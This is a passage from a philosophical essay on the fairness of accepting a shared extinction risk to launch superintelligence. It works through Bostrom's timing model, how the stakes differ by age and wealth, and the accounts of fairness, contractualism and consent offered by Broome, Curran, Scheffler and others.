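Bostrom conceded in his answers that he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is the correct one, only that it may be part of a more complex view, and that it is useful to examine one part at a time. He also found it plausible that people would quote the paper in the misleading way the first reader feared. But he maintained that governments decide on an even narrower basis, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. On families, he replied that concern for our children favours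 a later launch, while concern for our parents favours an earlier one.

These objections matter a great deal in deciding whether anyone should launch, but less in comparing the stakes among people now alive. This is because counting future generations would give a planner another reason not to launch without changing how many years Ada and Ben each stand to lose.

### How long to wait

Delaying the launch is an alternative to launching now or never, because further work on safety may reduce the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk x falls.

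Waiting a little longer reduces the risk at a rate of rx. In the meantime, people die at a rate of m₀, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − x of surviving the launch. A year of waiting is also a year of life, but that is worth only m₁, or 1/1,400 of the lifespan that a successful launch would bring. The best time to launch is when the gain from waiting equals the cost:

rx = m₀(1 − x) − m₁, which gives x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

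If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and x is about 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level from 50%, or eight months from 20%. Waiting any longer lowers average life expectancy, even though the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five.

Bostrom then divides the time into phases. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then slowing down, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers it to about 26%.

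How much people lose by waiting depends on what else could keep them alive. If another medical advance cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as such a system existed, the best pause in the same scenario would be 6.3 years. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would therefore weaken the case for hurrying.

### The same risk at different ages

Bostrom's averages can conceal opposite effects on different people. Take his second case, in which success adds 20 years, and suppose that it adds 20 years for everyone. Someone with L years left gains from a launch if

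(1 − x)(L + 20) > L, which means that x < 20 / (L + 20).

Bostrom doesn't work this case out by age, so the figures below are an illustration and not his results.

| Years left without a launch | Years left after success | Break-even risk | Expected years at a 30% risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 80% | 17.5 | +12.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 42 | +2 |
| 60 | 80 | 25% | 56 | −4 |

All three people face a 30% risk of dying, and they will all live or all die. Yet the launch more than triples the first person's life expectancy and shortens the third person's by four years. The equal risk doesn't mean that the launch treats them equally, because each stands to gain or lose a different amount. The average change is a gain of 3.5 years, so a planner who looks only at the average will not notice that the third person is worse off.

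If success meant 1,400 years for everyone, the break-even risks would be 99.6%, 97.1% and 95.7%. All three would then gain from launching at a 30% risk, and the young would have little reason to object on grounds of life expectancy. They would still disagree with the old about when to launch. We can see this by giving each person her own death rate in the timing model, again with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

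| Years left without a launch | Best risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | none |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

If everyone waits 9.4 years, which is best for the person with 40 years left, the person with 5 years left has only about a 15% chance of living to see the launch. If nobody waits, the person with 60 years left faces a 50% risk, which a delay of 12.7 years would have reduced to 13%. No launch date is best for all three, even though everyone alive at launch faces the same risk.

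Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that the people who control the decision may always be neither very old nor very sick. In that case they might favour waiting for decades, and so might their successors.

Concern for others can change what people want, and he gives the example of an old person with a beloved grandchild. In the case where success adds 20 years, suppose a grandmother has 5 years left and each of her grandchildren has 60. She cares about each grandchild's expected years as much as her own. At a 30% risk, she gains 12.5 expected years and each grandchild loses 4, so she would narrowly favour the launch if she had three grandchildren but oppose it if she had four.

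### Extra weight for the worse off

A planner might accept a loss for some people because others need the gain more. Prioritarians hold that a benefit of a given size matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom thinks this view favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick among them have less time to wait for better odds.

If the years of the three people in the first table count equally, a launch raises the expected total for any risk below 36%. If the planner doubles the weight of the person with 5 years left, the limit rises to 42%. She would then launch at a risk of 40%, although the second person would lose 4 expected years and the third would lose 12. If she instead doubles the weight of the person with 60 years left, the limit falls to 33%.

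So it matters a great deal who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers several answers, including those with the fewest years left, which would give priority to the old, and those who have lived the fewest years so far, which would give priority to the young. He rejects the second answer with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just for having lived less.

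A third answer is to compare people's total lifespans. In the example, both patients would die at 30, so neither has priority. In the real population, who has priority depends on what we expect from medicine. Bostrom estimates that, if recent progress continues in wealthy countries, people now about 80 will have the shortest total lifespans, because today's children will benefit from decades of further advances. People in poor countries are younger on average but live shorter lives, and they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

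The last answer is the most favourable to the young. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live beyond that age. The old would then have little to gain from longer life and little to lose in a catastrophe, and the best launch date would be significantly later. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a 90-year-old has as strong a claim to another decade as a 20-year-old.

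### Do the young have a fairness complaint?

At a 30% risk, a 20-year-old who loses four expected years has a reason to dislike the launch, but whether she can call it unfair depends on what we compare. Suppose the three people are aged 85, 40 and 20.

| Age | Years left: without a launch / expected with it | Total lifespan: without a launch / expected with it |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 / 17.5 | 90 / 102.5 |
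| 40 | 40 / 42 | 80 / 82 |
| 20 | 60 / 56 | 80 / 76 |

If fairness concerns the years people have left, the launch makes things more equal, since it narrows the gap between the oldest and the youngest from 55 years to 38.5. But it makes things less equal if fairness concerns whole lives, because the oldest person's expected lead over the youngest in total lifespan grows from 10 years to 26.5.

On Broome's theory, the answer also depends on what people have a claim to, as it did for young and old patients who need the same scarce treatment. Suppose people have a claim to about 70 years. The 85-year-old has already had them, while the 20-year-old is still 50 years short. If the catastrophe happens, they die on the same day, but only the 20-year-old's claim goes unmet. The outcome in which everyone dies is then not equal in the way fairness requires, so the 20-year-old has a comparative complaint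 even though the odds were the same.

If people have a claim only to equal treatment, such as equal protection from being killed, the uniform risk satisfies that claim and the young person's complaint fails. She also can't rely simply on having more to lose. Piller notes that a larger benefit doesn't always make a claim stronger. For example, we don't think a cheerful patient has a stronger claim to treatment than a gloomy one, although the cheerful patient may get more out of life.

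The claim to a reasonably long life is the better basis for the complaint, but it doesn't support the young as a group. A 30-year-old with a fatal illness may also have only 5 years left. She will die at 35 without a launch and can expect to reach 47.5 with one. If people have a claim to 70 years, hers is further from being met than anyone else's in the example, so she has the strongest case for going ahead. A healthy 20-year-old therefore has a good fairness complaint against a launch that mainly extends the lives of people who have already had long lives, but a much weaker one if the launch is the only hope for dying people her own age.

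### Who receives the gains

Even people of the same age may have different stakes. Suppose that two 40-year-olds have 40 years left and face a 30% risk of death, but only one of them will get the treatment that adds 20 years. The one who gets it gains 2 expected years. The other loses 12, and her break-even risk is zero because she shares the danger without any benefit.

Between these extremes, let s be a person's chance of getting the treatment if the launch succeeds. Someone with 40 years left breaks even at a risk of

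20s / (40 + 20s).

With a 50% chance of treatment, the limit falls from 33% to 20%. But if the treatment leads to 1,400 years of life, even a 1% chance of getting it gives a limit of 25%. A very large gain can dominate a calculation of expected years even when it is unlikely. Someone with a 99% chance of being left out may well doubt that she has a fair share in the gamble.

Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that the people who carry out a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". He leaves these inequalities outside the scope of his paper because they concern who develops the technology and how, more than when. But they also affect his argument that the poor have the most to gain. If success would make a poor person's life ten times as good and add 20 years to it, her break-even risk is 93%. But if the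 new wealth and medicine never reach her, she has no reason to accept any risk. The prioritarian case for an early launch therefore depends on the benefits reaching the poor, which is an assumption built into the model.

Developers who expect to profit would die in the catastrophe too, but accepting that risk shows only that they think the gamble is worth taking for themselves.

### Who might survive

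A catastrophe might not kill everyone. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can be read as the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. He adds that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of launching a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might then be as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everybody. This reading treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to any other prospect in which a tenth of the population dies on average. These prospects are very different for fairness, because a catastrophe that kills only some people might spare Ben, who has access to a shelter, and kill Ada, who does not.

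| Catastrophe | Ada's risk | Ben's risk | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, kills everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% chance, kills a random half | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% chance, kills the half without shelters | 20% | 0 | 10% |

If the victims are random, Ada and Ben have equal odds, but one may die while the other survives. The correlation between their deaths is about 0.44. If survival depends on shelters, their odds are unequal too, and Ada can make Diamond's complaint.

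A shelter doesn't have to be perfect to have this effect. Suppose it only halves the danger, so that Ada's risk is 10% and Ben's is 5%. By the limit that Bernard and colleagues give, the highest possible correlation is then

√[ (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.95) ] ≈ 0.69.

There is still at least a 5% chance that Ada dies and Ben lives. If the shelter reduced Ben's risk to 1%, the correlation could not exceed 0.30. A risk can therefore be perfectly shared only if nobody's money, location or connections would improve their chances at all.

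A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used Bostrom's footnote against him. Suppose we could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Most people would find this abhorrent, but in the simple model it has the same value as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. The reader added that the shared gamble is worse if we care at all about the future, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

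Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good or bad. He also pointed out that the killing would leave people with radically unequal outcomes, which matters to many egalitarians. This second answer gives a reason to prefer the shared gamble, as Fleurbaey's work on equal outcomes shows. The first is less convincing as a defence of those who launch the system, because they aren't merely allowing something to happen.

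### Whose estimate of the risk?

We have assumed that everyone agrees on the risk, but Bostrom notes that people disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and how good life would be afterwards. For example, AI researchers gave a wide range of answers in the survey that Kauk reports. For the three people who would each gain 20 years from success, whether there is any conflict depends on the estimate of the risk.

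| Years left without a launch | Change if the risk is 5% | If it is 30% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +18.75 | +12.5 | +7.5 |
| 40 | +17 | +2 | −10 |
| 60 | +16 | −4 | −20 |

If the risk is 5%, everyone gains by a similar amount, but if it is 50%, only the person with 5 years left gains. A company that puts the risk at 5% can sincerely believe it is benefiting everyone, while a critic who puts it at 50% believes the company is taking 20 years of life from each young person. Both agree that everyone faces the same risk, so its equality gives us no reason to use the company's estimate instead of the critic's. The company may also be inclined to choose a low estimate if it stands to profit.

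Better evidence would help, but it might not settle the matter. In one of Bostrom's models, developers repeatedly test a system that fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. He says that such tests can separate clearly terrible systems from others but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The developers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so their initial estimate is 50%. If the system passes one test, their estimate falls to about 20%, even before counting any improvement in safety. A critic who puts 90% probability on a risk of 95% and 10% on a risk of 5% would lower her estimate from 86% to about 34% after the same test. For someone with 60 years left to live, whose break-even risk is 25%, the launch would then be a good bet by the developers' estimate but a bad one by the critic's.

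## What each person can object to on her own account

Suppose Ada and Ben are the same age, have equally strong claims to survive and would share equally in any benefits. Someone exposes them to a gamble in which both die if a coin lands heads, and it lands heads. Neither could complain of being treated worse than the other, but each could have objected in advance that the gamble might kill them. The strength of this objection depends on what supports it and on what other people would lose if the gamble did not go ahead.

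### Claims that ought to be met

Broome allows for this objection outside his theory of fairness. In a passage that Piller quotes, Broome writes that everyone's claim to a good "should, prima facie, be satisfied", meaning that we should meet it unless there is a weightier reason not to. This satisfaction requirement applies even when no question of fairness arises.

Piller points out that claims add up under this requirement, although they don't within fairness. The more claims we meet, the better. If all the claims are claims to survive and are equally strong, we can measure how badly a prospect does by the expected number of unmet claims.

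| Prospect for Ada and Ben | Fair by Broome's tests? | Expected unmet claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both certain to live | yes | 0 |
| Shared risk of 0.1% | yes | 0.002 |
| Shared risk of 1/2 | yes | 1 |
| Lottery | in chances only | 1 |
| Both certain to die | yes | 2 |

The satisfaction requirement distinguishes among the four prospects in which Ada and Ben share a fate, although all four pass Broome's tests. It ranks the lottery and the shared risk of 1/2 equally, so a preference between those two needs some other justification.

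This measure assumes that a claim to survive concerns only the outcome. Suppose a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. She is alive, so he has met her claim to survive, yet most people would say he owed her more. If people also have a claim that nobody endanger their lives without good reason, a reckless gamble violates it whatever the outcome. Broome includes a right to life among his examples of what gives rise to claims, which allows for such a claim but doesn't establish it.

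Piller also concedes that Broome's theory seems to condone violations of rights if we look only at the part about fairness. The satisfaction requirement corrects this, but it is only one consideration among others. Some philosophers regard rights as side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person however much good would come of it. Piller notes that such rights don't fit into Broome's general theory. Under that theory, then, a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh 8 billion claims to life.

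### Fairness without comparison

Other philosophers think that leaving a claim unmet can itself be unfair, even when everyone gets the same treatment. Hooker (2005) assesses Broome's theory in *Fairness* and holds that fairness requires "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims". Saunders imagines owing £20 to one friend and £10 to another, and having the money to repay them. He thinks it would be unfair to burn the money, even though that would treat both friends alike.

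Wintein and Heilmann call this absolute fairness in *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (2024). They count Hooker, Saunders, Lazenby and Curtis among its supporters, though they say Saunders and Lazenby raise it only in passing. Curtis built a theory around it, but *To be fair* (2023) objects that he considers how much people have a claim to and ignores how strong their claims are.

Wintein and Heilmann use both the amount of a claim and its strength. The amount is how much of the good would meet the claim in full. The strength is how much reason there is to meet it, compared with other people's claims. In their main example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong because he promised to repay both men. If he pays them 10 and 30, he meets half of each claim. If he pays them 5 and 15, he meets a quarter of each and keeps 20 that he owes,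 but by Broome's formula this is equally fair.

Romeo's creditors have absolute claims, meaning he owes each of them the full amount regardless of what he owes anyone else. A business partner, by contrast, is entitled only to a share of the joint profits that depends on what the other partners contributed. A claim to life is surely absolute, so Ada's claim is not merely to a fair share of whatever survival is available.

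Wintein and Heilmann's fairness formula combines three requirements:

1. Meet absolute claims as far as possible, without giving anyone more than she has a claim to.
2. Meet individuals' claims in proportion to their strength.
3. If these conflict, follow the first, but depart from the second as little as possible.

To apply the formula, they begin with a weighted proportional share for each person. If E is the amount to be divided, up to the total that people have claims to, and person i has a claim of amount aᵢ and strength sᵢ, then

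share of person i = E × sᵢaᵢ / (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ).

Under their absolute priority rule, anyone whose share is larger than her claim gets only the amount of her claim. The others then divide what is left by the same formula, and the process repeats until no share is too large. Suppose Romeo has 80 and owes 20 to Abram, 60 to Benvolio and 40 to Capulet, and Abram's claim is twice as strong as each of the other two. The first round gives them 22.86, 34.29 and 22.86, respectively. Abram's share is more than he is owed, so he gets 20. Benvolio then gets 36 of the remaining 60, and Capulet gets 24.

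### Applying the priority rule to survival

This rule avoids the strangest implication of Broome's formula. If Ada's claim to survive is twice as strong as Ben's, strict proportion is satisfied if both die but not if both survive. Under the priority rule, there are two lives to distribute and each person has a claim to one. The first round gives Ada 4/3 of a life and Ben 2/3. Ada's extra third exceeds her claim, so it goes to Ben, and each gets one life. Wintein and Heilmann reach the same result for debts, and remark that "fairness should not demand to level down". Absolute fairness likewise never supports closing Ada's shelter, because closing it would not meet any claim of Ben's.

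Their theory so far covers only goods that can be divided, and survival cannot be. This restriction causes no problem when everyone can live, because the rule then assigns only whole lives. But if a lifeboat had only one place, the rule would give Ada two thirds of it, even though the place cannot be divided.

The theory also has no rule for gambles, but we don't need one if refusing a shared risk would keep Ada and Ben alive. Refusing meets both their claims however the coin lands, whereas accepting meets both on tails and neither on heads. Someone who believes in absolute fairness can therefore say that the gamble is unfair to each of them, even though it treats them identically.

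Promising them wealth if they survive would not help either. Wintein and Heilmann hold that a claim cannot be more than fully met, so if Romeo owes Abram 20 and gives him 30, the extra 10 is a gift. If Ada has a claim to go on living but no claim to become rich, the chance of riches is also a gift, and it cannot make up for a threat to her life.

Absolute fairness is less helpful in the earlier case of the dangerous technology that could cure Ben. Refusing the technology meets only Ada's claim, while using it will meet either both claims or neither. For Wintein and Heilmann, one result meets individuals' claims to a larger extent than another only if it is at least as good for every claimant and better for someone. By that standard, success is better than refusal and refusal is better than failure, but the standard does not rank refusal against a gamble between success and failure. Like Broome's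 theory, theirs leaves open how much risk the cure would justify.

### Does it matter whether we call it unfair?

Wintein and Heilmann assume that fairness has an absolute side, without arguing for it. Ordinary usage partly supports them, since Saunders's debtor does seem to treat his friends unfairly by burning the money. But the word "unfair" sounds wrong when only one person is affected. If Ada lived alone on an island and someone blew it up for fun, "unfair" would be an odd description of what he did to her.

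Ada's complaint is that someone gambled with a life he had a duty to spare, and it has the same basis and strength whether we call the act unfair or simply wrong. But the choice of word affects what a defender of the gamble can say. If Broome is right, a company that puts everyone at equal risk can truthfully call the gamble fair, and its critics have to explain why fairness isn't enough. Hooker's view would make the company's statement false whenever it could have met everyone's claims by not gambling.

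The two views can also imply different choices. Broome weighs fairness against other goods, including the satisfaction of claims, so in principle a large enough gain in equality could justify closing Ada's shelter. Under the priority rule, no gain in equality could justify closing it.

### One complaint at a time

Neither the satisfaction requirement nor absolute fairness explains how to compare Ada's complaint with the complaints of people who would lose something if nobody ran the risk. Contractualism offers a method. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, as Curran describes it, people can reject a principle only because of what it would do to them, not because it would make the world worse overall. We must also compare each person's complaint separately with each complaint on the other side, without adding complaints together. If we can either save one person's life or cure a hundred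 headaches, we should save the life, because death is worse than any single headache.

If a loss is uncertain, we discount the complaint by the improbability of the loss. If Ada has 40 years left to live, a 10% risk of immediate death therefore gives her an ex ante complaint about a loss of four expected years.

Ex post complaints belong to whoever ends up harmed. Curran shows how much this can matter with a disease that threatens a million people. Without treatment, exactly one of them will die, but nobody can tell who. A pill would remove the danger but make everyone nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, all million people have a complaint against the pill and nobody has one against withholding it. Ex post, someone will certainly die without the pill, and that person's complaint outweighs any single person's complaint about nausea.

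Often we don't know how many people will die. Curran says that for independent risks, the ex post complaints then have different discounts, which follow a binomial distribution. We can make this precise by numbering the complaints and multiplying the k-th one by the probability that at least k people die. The three cases then look like this:

| Case | Ex ante: Ada, Ben | Ex post: first death, second death |
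|---|---|---|
| Fixed victim | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Lottery | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Shared risk | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the lottery, Ada and Ben each have half a complaint ex ante, but ex post there is one complaint of certain death. For the shared risk, the ex ante and ex post figures are the same, whatever the size of the population. If either everyone dies or nobody does, the probability that at least k people die, for any k from 1 to the whole population, equals the probability of the catastrophe, which is also each person's individual risk.

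If 8 billion people share a single 10% risk of death, each has a complaint at a tenth of full strength, whether complaints are assessed ex ante or ex post. If each person instead faces an independent 10% risk, there are about 800 million ex post complaints at almost full strength, because it is almost certain that about that many people will die. People who take a shared risk never have to justify their decision to someone who was bound to die because of it.

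### A hundred million people against Arthur

Curran's case Chancy Treatment shows an awkward consequence of the discount. The pill would remove a 0.005% risk of fatal disease from each of 100 million people. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is 99.999% certain to cure him. We can afford either the pills or Arthur's treatment.

If we judge complaints ex ante, by the risks people face beforehand, Arthur's is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. The others may not add their complaints together, so we should treat Arthur. If we judge complaints ex post, by how people actually fare, whether we should treat him depends on whether the others' risks are independent.

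| Ex post complaint | Strength if risks are independent | Strength if the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | almost 100% | 0.005% |
| 4,850th | about 98% | 0.005% |
| 5,000th | about 50% | 0.005% |
| 5,150th | about 2% | 0.005% |
| 100,000,000th | practically nil | 0.005% |

If the risks are independent, thousands of people have complaints nearly as strong as Arthur's. Curran notes that contractualists allow us to save the greater number in such a case, and may even require it, so we should apparently choose the pills. In her dependent version, either all 100 million people will get the disease or none will. No one else's complaint is then close to as strong as Arthur's, and we should treat him on either view. If we filled in every row of the table, each column would add up to 5,000 expected deaths, but under contractualism we can't add them.

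Curran argues against longtermism, the view that we often ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Efforts to prevent a distant catastrophe typically reduce each person's risk by a tiny amount, so she thinks the complaints of the people they would protect are too weak to compete with those of people we could help today.

### The volcano

The obvious reply is that contractualism must be mistaken. Curran considers a volcano above a city of 10 million people that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone there. An engineering project would protect the city completely, but the same money could instead save Donald, a patient in a distant city who will otherwise die. Each resident's complaint is 1/2,000 as strong as Donald's, so contractualism favours saving Donald. Yet it seems sensible, and perhaps obligatory, for a government to protect the city.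 Curran agrees that a contractualist would find it hard to accept saving Donald instead.

She replies that we can judge whole programmes instead of single projects. Protecting one city will probably save nobody, but protecting enough of them will probably save someone. If each project has an independent 1 in N chance of preventing a disaster, the chance that at least one of X projects does so is

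1 − (1 − 1/N)ˣ.

For the volcano, N is 2,000, so by this formula it would take about 2,400 similar projects to reach a 70% chance and about 4,600 to reach 90%. The ex post complaints in favour of the programme would then be nearly as strong as those of patients like Donald. Curran doesn't think this would justify a programme against far-future catastrophes, because each measure makes so little difference that the programme would need an impractical number of them.

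She admits that her reply has problems. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. A contractualist could solve this by following philosophers such as Alex Voorhoeve, who let weaker complaints add up if they are close enough in strength to the one they oppose. Another problem is that a useless project could go unnoticed in a good programme, because the programme as a whole would still be likely to save lives.

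The reply also works only ex post. For any one resident, the project under her own volcano removes a risk of 0.05%, even if thousands of other cities are protected too. So an ex ante contractualist still has to choose Donald.

Curran's second reply is that the chance of saving anyone can be low for different reasons. Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when disaster strikes. They will probably save nobody in the near future only because a disaster is unlikely, and they are more likely to be useful over a longer period. With far-future catastrophes, the main obstacle is our lack of control. The catastrophe may even be likely, but we have little idea how to prevent it, and a longer period doesn't make our efforts more reliable.

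Precautions against an AI catastrophe could fall on either side of this line. A dependable way to shut down a dangerous system would resemble an evacuation plan, while a speculative research project that might influence AI in a thousand years would not.

### Creating a risk and failing to remove one

The complaints of the 100 million people are weak because the pill would improve each person's chance of survival by only 0.005 percentage points. Exposing everyone to a 10% risk of death worsens each person's chance by 2,000 times as much, so Curran's argument doesn't imply that complaints about that risk are weak. If a person has 40 years left to live, her complaint alone outweighs an investor's lost profits or a customer's wait for a better product.

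The strength of a person's complaint about an act depends on how much the act changes her risk, not on how high the risk is. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and a safety project would lower it to 9.995%. Each person's complaint against not funding the project is as weak as a complaint about the pill. But if a company is creating the whole risk and could remove it by stopping, each person has a complaint against the company for the full 10%. So a person can have a weak complaint against a government that declines to fund a precaution and still have a strong one against whoever makes the precaution necessary.

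This creates a loophole for risks that build up in small steps. If 2,000 decisions each add an independent risk of 0.005%, the total risk is about 9.5%, yet each decision-maker can say that their own decision gives nobody more than a tiny complaint. Similarly, if a company joins a race and the total risk is 10%, but its rivals would have created a 9% risk without it, the company may claim responsibility for only one percentage point.

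In her first reply, Curran justifies a programme of precautions as a whole, although its parts would not be justified one at a time. This suggests that we can also condemn a series of dangerous steps as a whole. Contractualism is well suited to this because it judges principles for everyone to follow. A principle that lets each company add a little to the danger as long as others do would permit the whole risk.

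A harder problem is that comparing complaints one at a time can favour the gamble. Suppose the technology that would cure Ben has a 10% chance of killing everyone, not just him and Ada. If nobody uses it, Ben loses a 90% chance of survival. If someone uses it, each healthy person faces a 10% risk of death. Ben's complaint is nine times as strong as any of theirs, and it remains the strongest even if there are 8 billion of them. The gamble would then cause 800 million expected deaths to save fewer than one person on average. Unless complaints are added together, Ben's prevails at any risk below 50%.

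Voorhoeve's approach could avoid this result if a 10% risk of death is close enough to Ben's loss for the complaints to be added together, which is disputable. Another answer is that killing people requires a stronger justification than failing to save someone. Using the technology might kill people who were in no danger, whereas refusing it leaves Ben with a disease nobody gave him. Chancy Treatment doesn't test this distinction, because both its options are ways of helping. A contractualist could say that healthy people can reasonably reject a principle that lets others risk killing them to cure someone else. I think this is the better answer, but it won't persuade consequentialists who see no moral difference between killing and letting die.

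### What people lose when nobody survives them

We have counted only one loss for each person, her own death, which would be the same if she died alone. In his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to count more. By "afterlife" he means that other people live on after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their full lives but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He expects that many of their activities would then seem pointless to them. A cancer researcher, for example, may see little reason to continue if nobody will be alive to receive the cure.

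In this story, the people one loves would die prematurely, which might explain the reaction. Scheffler therefore adds a second story, in which nobody dies prematurely but humanity has become infertile. He thinks this would also cause widespread apathy and despair. If so, much of what we value depends on the future existence of strangers. Scheffler even suggests that their existence matters more to us in some respects than our own survival, because we manage to live purposeful lives while knowing that we will die.

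If he is right, dying with everyone else is worse for Ada than dying alone. Let d be what she loses by dying, and let e be the further loss to her if nobody is left to continue what she cared about. Her complaint against a shared risk of p is then

p × (d + e).

In the earlier lifeboat example, an aversion to large death tolls seemed to be the planner's concern and not the passengers'. On Scheffler's argument, however, part of the difference between extinction and a single death is a loss to each person. Suppose a person loses d by dying alone and a further e if everyone else dies too. If e is half as large as d, a shared 10% risk gives her as strong a complaint as a 15% risk of dying alone.

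His predictions are open to doubt because they rest on imagined cases. In comments published in the same book, Harry Frankfurt replied that much of what we care about, such as friendship and music, would still be worthwhile without future generations. Susan Wolf pointed out that we already expect humanity to die out one day. It is unclear why an early end should make our activities pointless if a distant one doesn't.

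It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to a catastrophe that kills everyone at once, because Scheffler's characters go on living and know what is coming. If Ada dies without warning, she never feels that her work has become pointless, so e counts as a loss only if events can be bad for her without her experiencing them. But anyone who thinks a painless, unexpected death is bad for the person who dies already accepts something similar.

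People who know about a 10% risk of extinction may worry about it or give up long-term plans. The risk itself causes these harms, even if everyone survives, so we shouldn't discount complaints about them to a tenth.

### Which reasons against extinction count as complaints

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons.

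No one can object on her own account to the loss of civilisation as such, because it is not a loss to any particular person. Ada can't complain on behalf of music or science, but Scheffler's argument may allow her to complain that the end of science would defeat the purpose of her life's work. The distress this causes her would fit Finneron-Burns's fourth reason.

Her grounds for excluding people who would never be born are more controversial. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) quotes her as writing that we can only wrong someone "who did, does or will actually exist". On her view, if we don't create a person, nobody bears the burden of our decision. She adds that existence is not an interest but a condition for having interests.

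Beard and Kaczmarek object that she counts burdens and leaves out benefits. They rely on a late paper by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a good life can be good for a person even if it isn't better for her than never existing. On this view, we can fail to give someone a benefit without making her worse off. They also point out that bringing someone into a life of misery would clearly be against her interests, so an interest can't be excluded just because it depends on her being created.

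Finneron-Burns warns that if possible people could complain about not being created, almost anything we do would be wrong, since nearly every act prevents someone from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims could count for something even if the claims of existing people take priority. They accept that a contractualist can still legitimately deny that possible people have claims.

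Even if possible people can complain, the size of their complaints again depends on the standpoint. Any particular possible person is very unlikely to be born whatever we do, because small changes in who meets whom, and when, lead to different children. Ex ante, she therefore loses almost nothing from a 10% risk of extinction. Ex post, if humanity would otherwise continue, some future people, whoever they would have been, would never live because of the catastrophe, and their complaints keep a tenth of their full weight. The two standpoints give the same answer about a shared risk only for people who already exist.

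## Who decides, and whether anyone agreed

Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of killing both Ada and Ben. In one version, they talk it over and both agree to it. In another, Ada takes it for both of them while Ben is asleep. The social prospect is the same either way, because it doesn't include who chose. But in the second version, Ben can object that Ada staked his life without asking him. His complaint is partly comparative, because Ada had a say and he didn't, but he could also object if a stranger had decided for both of them.

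Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks standard risk analysis misses complaints about who decides and whether anyone agreed, because it considers only probabilities and the value of outcomes. He argues that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, so risks don't simply exist by themselves. In disputes about nuclear power, for example, supporters stress how small the risks are, while opponents question the act of risking a disaster at all. Two people can therefore agree on the probabilities and the value of the outcomes and still disagree about whether anyone had the right to take the risk.

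### Asking everyone

A direct way to get that right is to ask. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, and they refuse. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release the AI model GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives might be at stake. Häggström admits that nobody has reliable estimates of the risk from a new AI model, and that both the possible benefits and the possible losses are vastly greater than in the taxi. But he thinks Altman has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver does.

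The standard objection to requiring consent is that it gives everyone a veto. As Hansson points out, you could stop anyone from driving in your town, and your neighbours could stop you from heating your house with coal, because the emissions threaten their health. People living under a flight path could ground the planes, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

This objection is weaker if we require consent only for risks of killing everyone. A veto on one dangerous project would stop only that project, whereas a veto on cars, heating and aircraft would bring modern life to a halt. The requirement would still need a minimum probability below which consent isn't needed, because, as Häggström notes, even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

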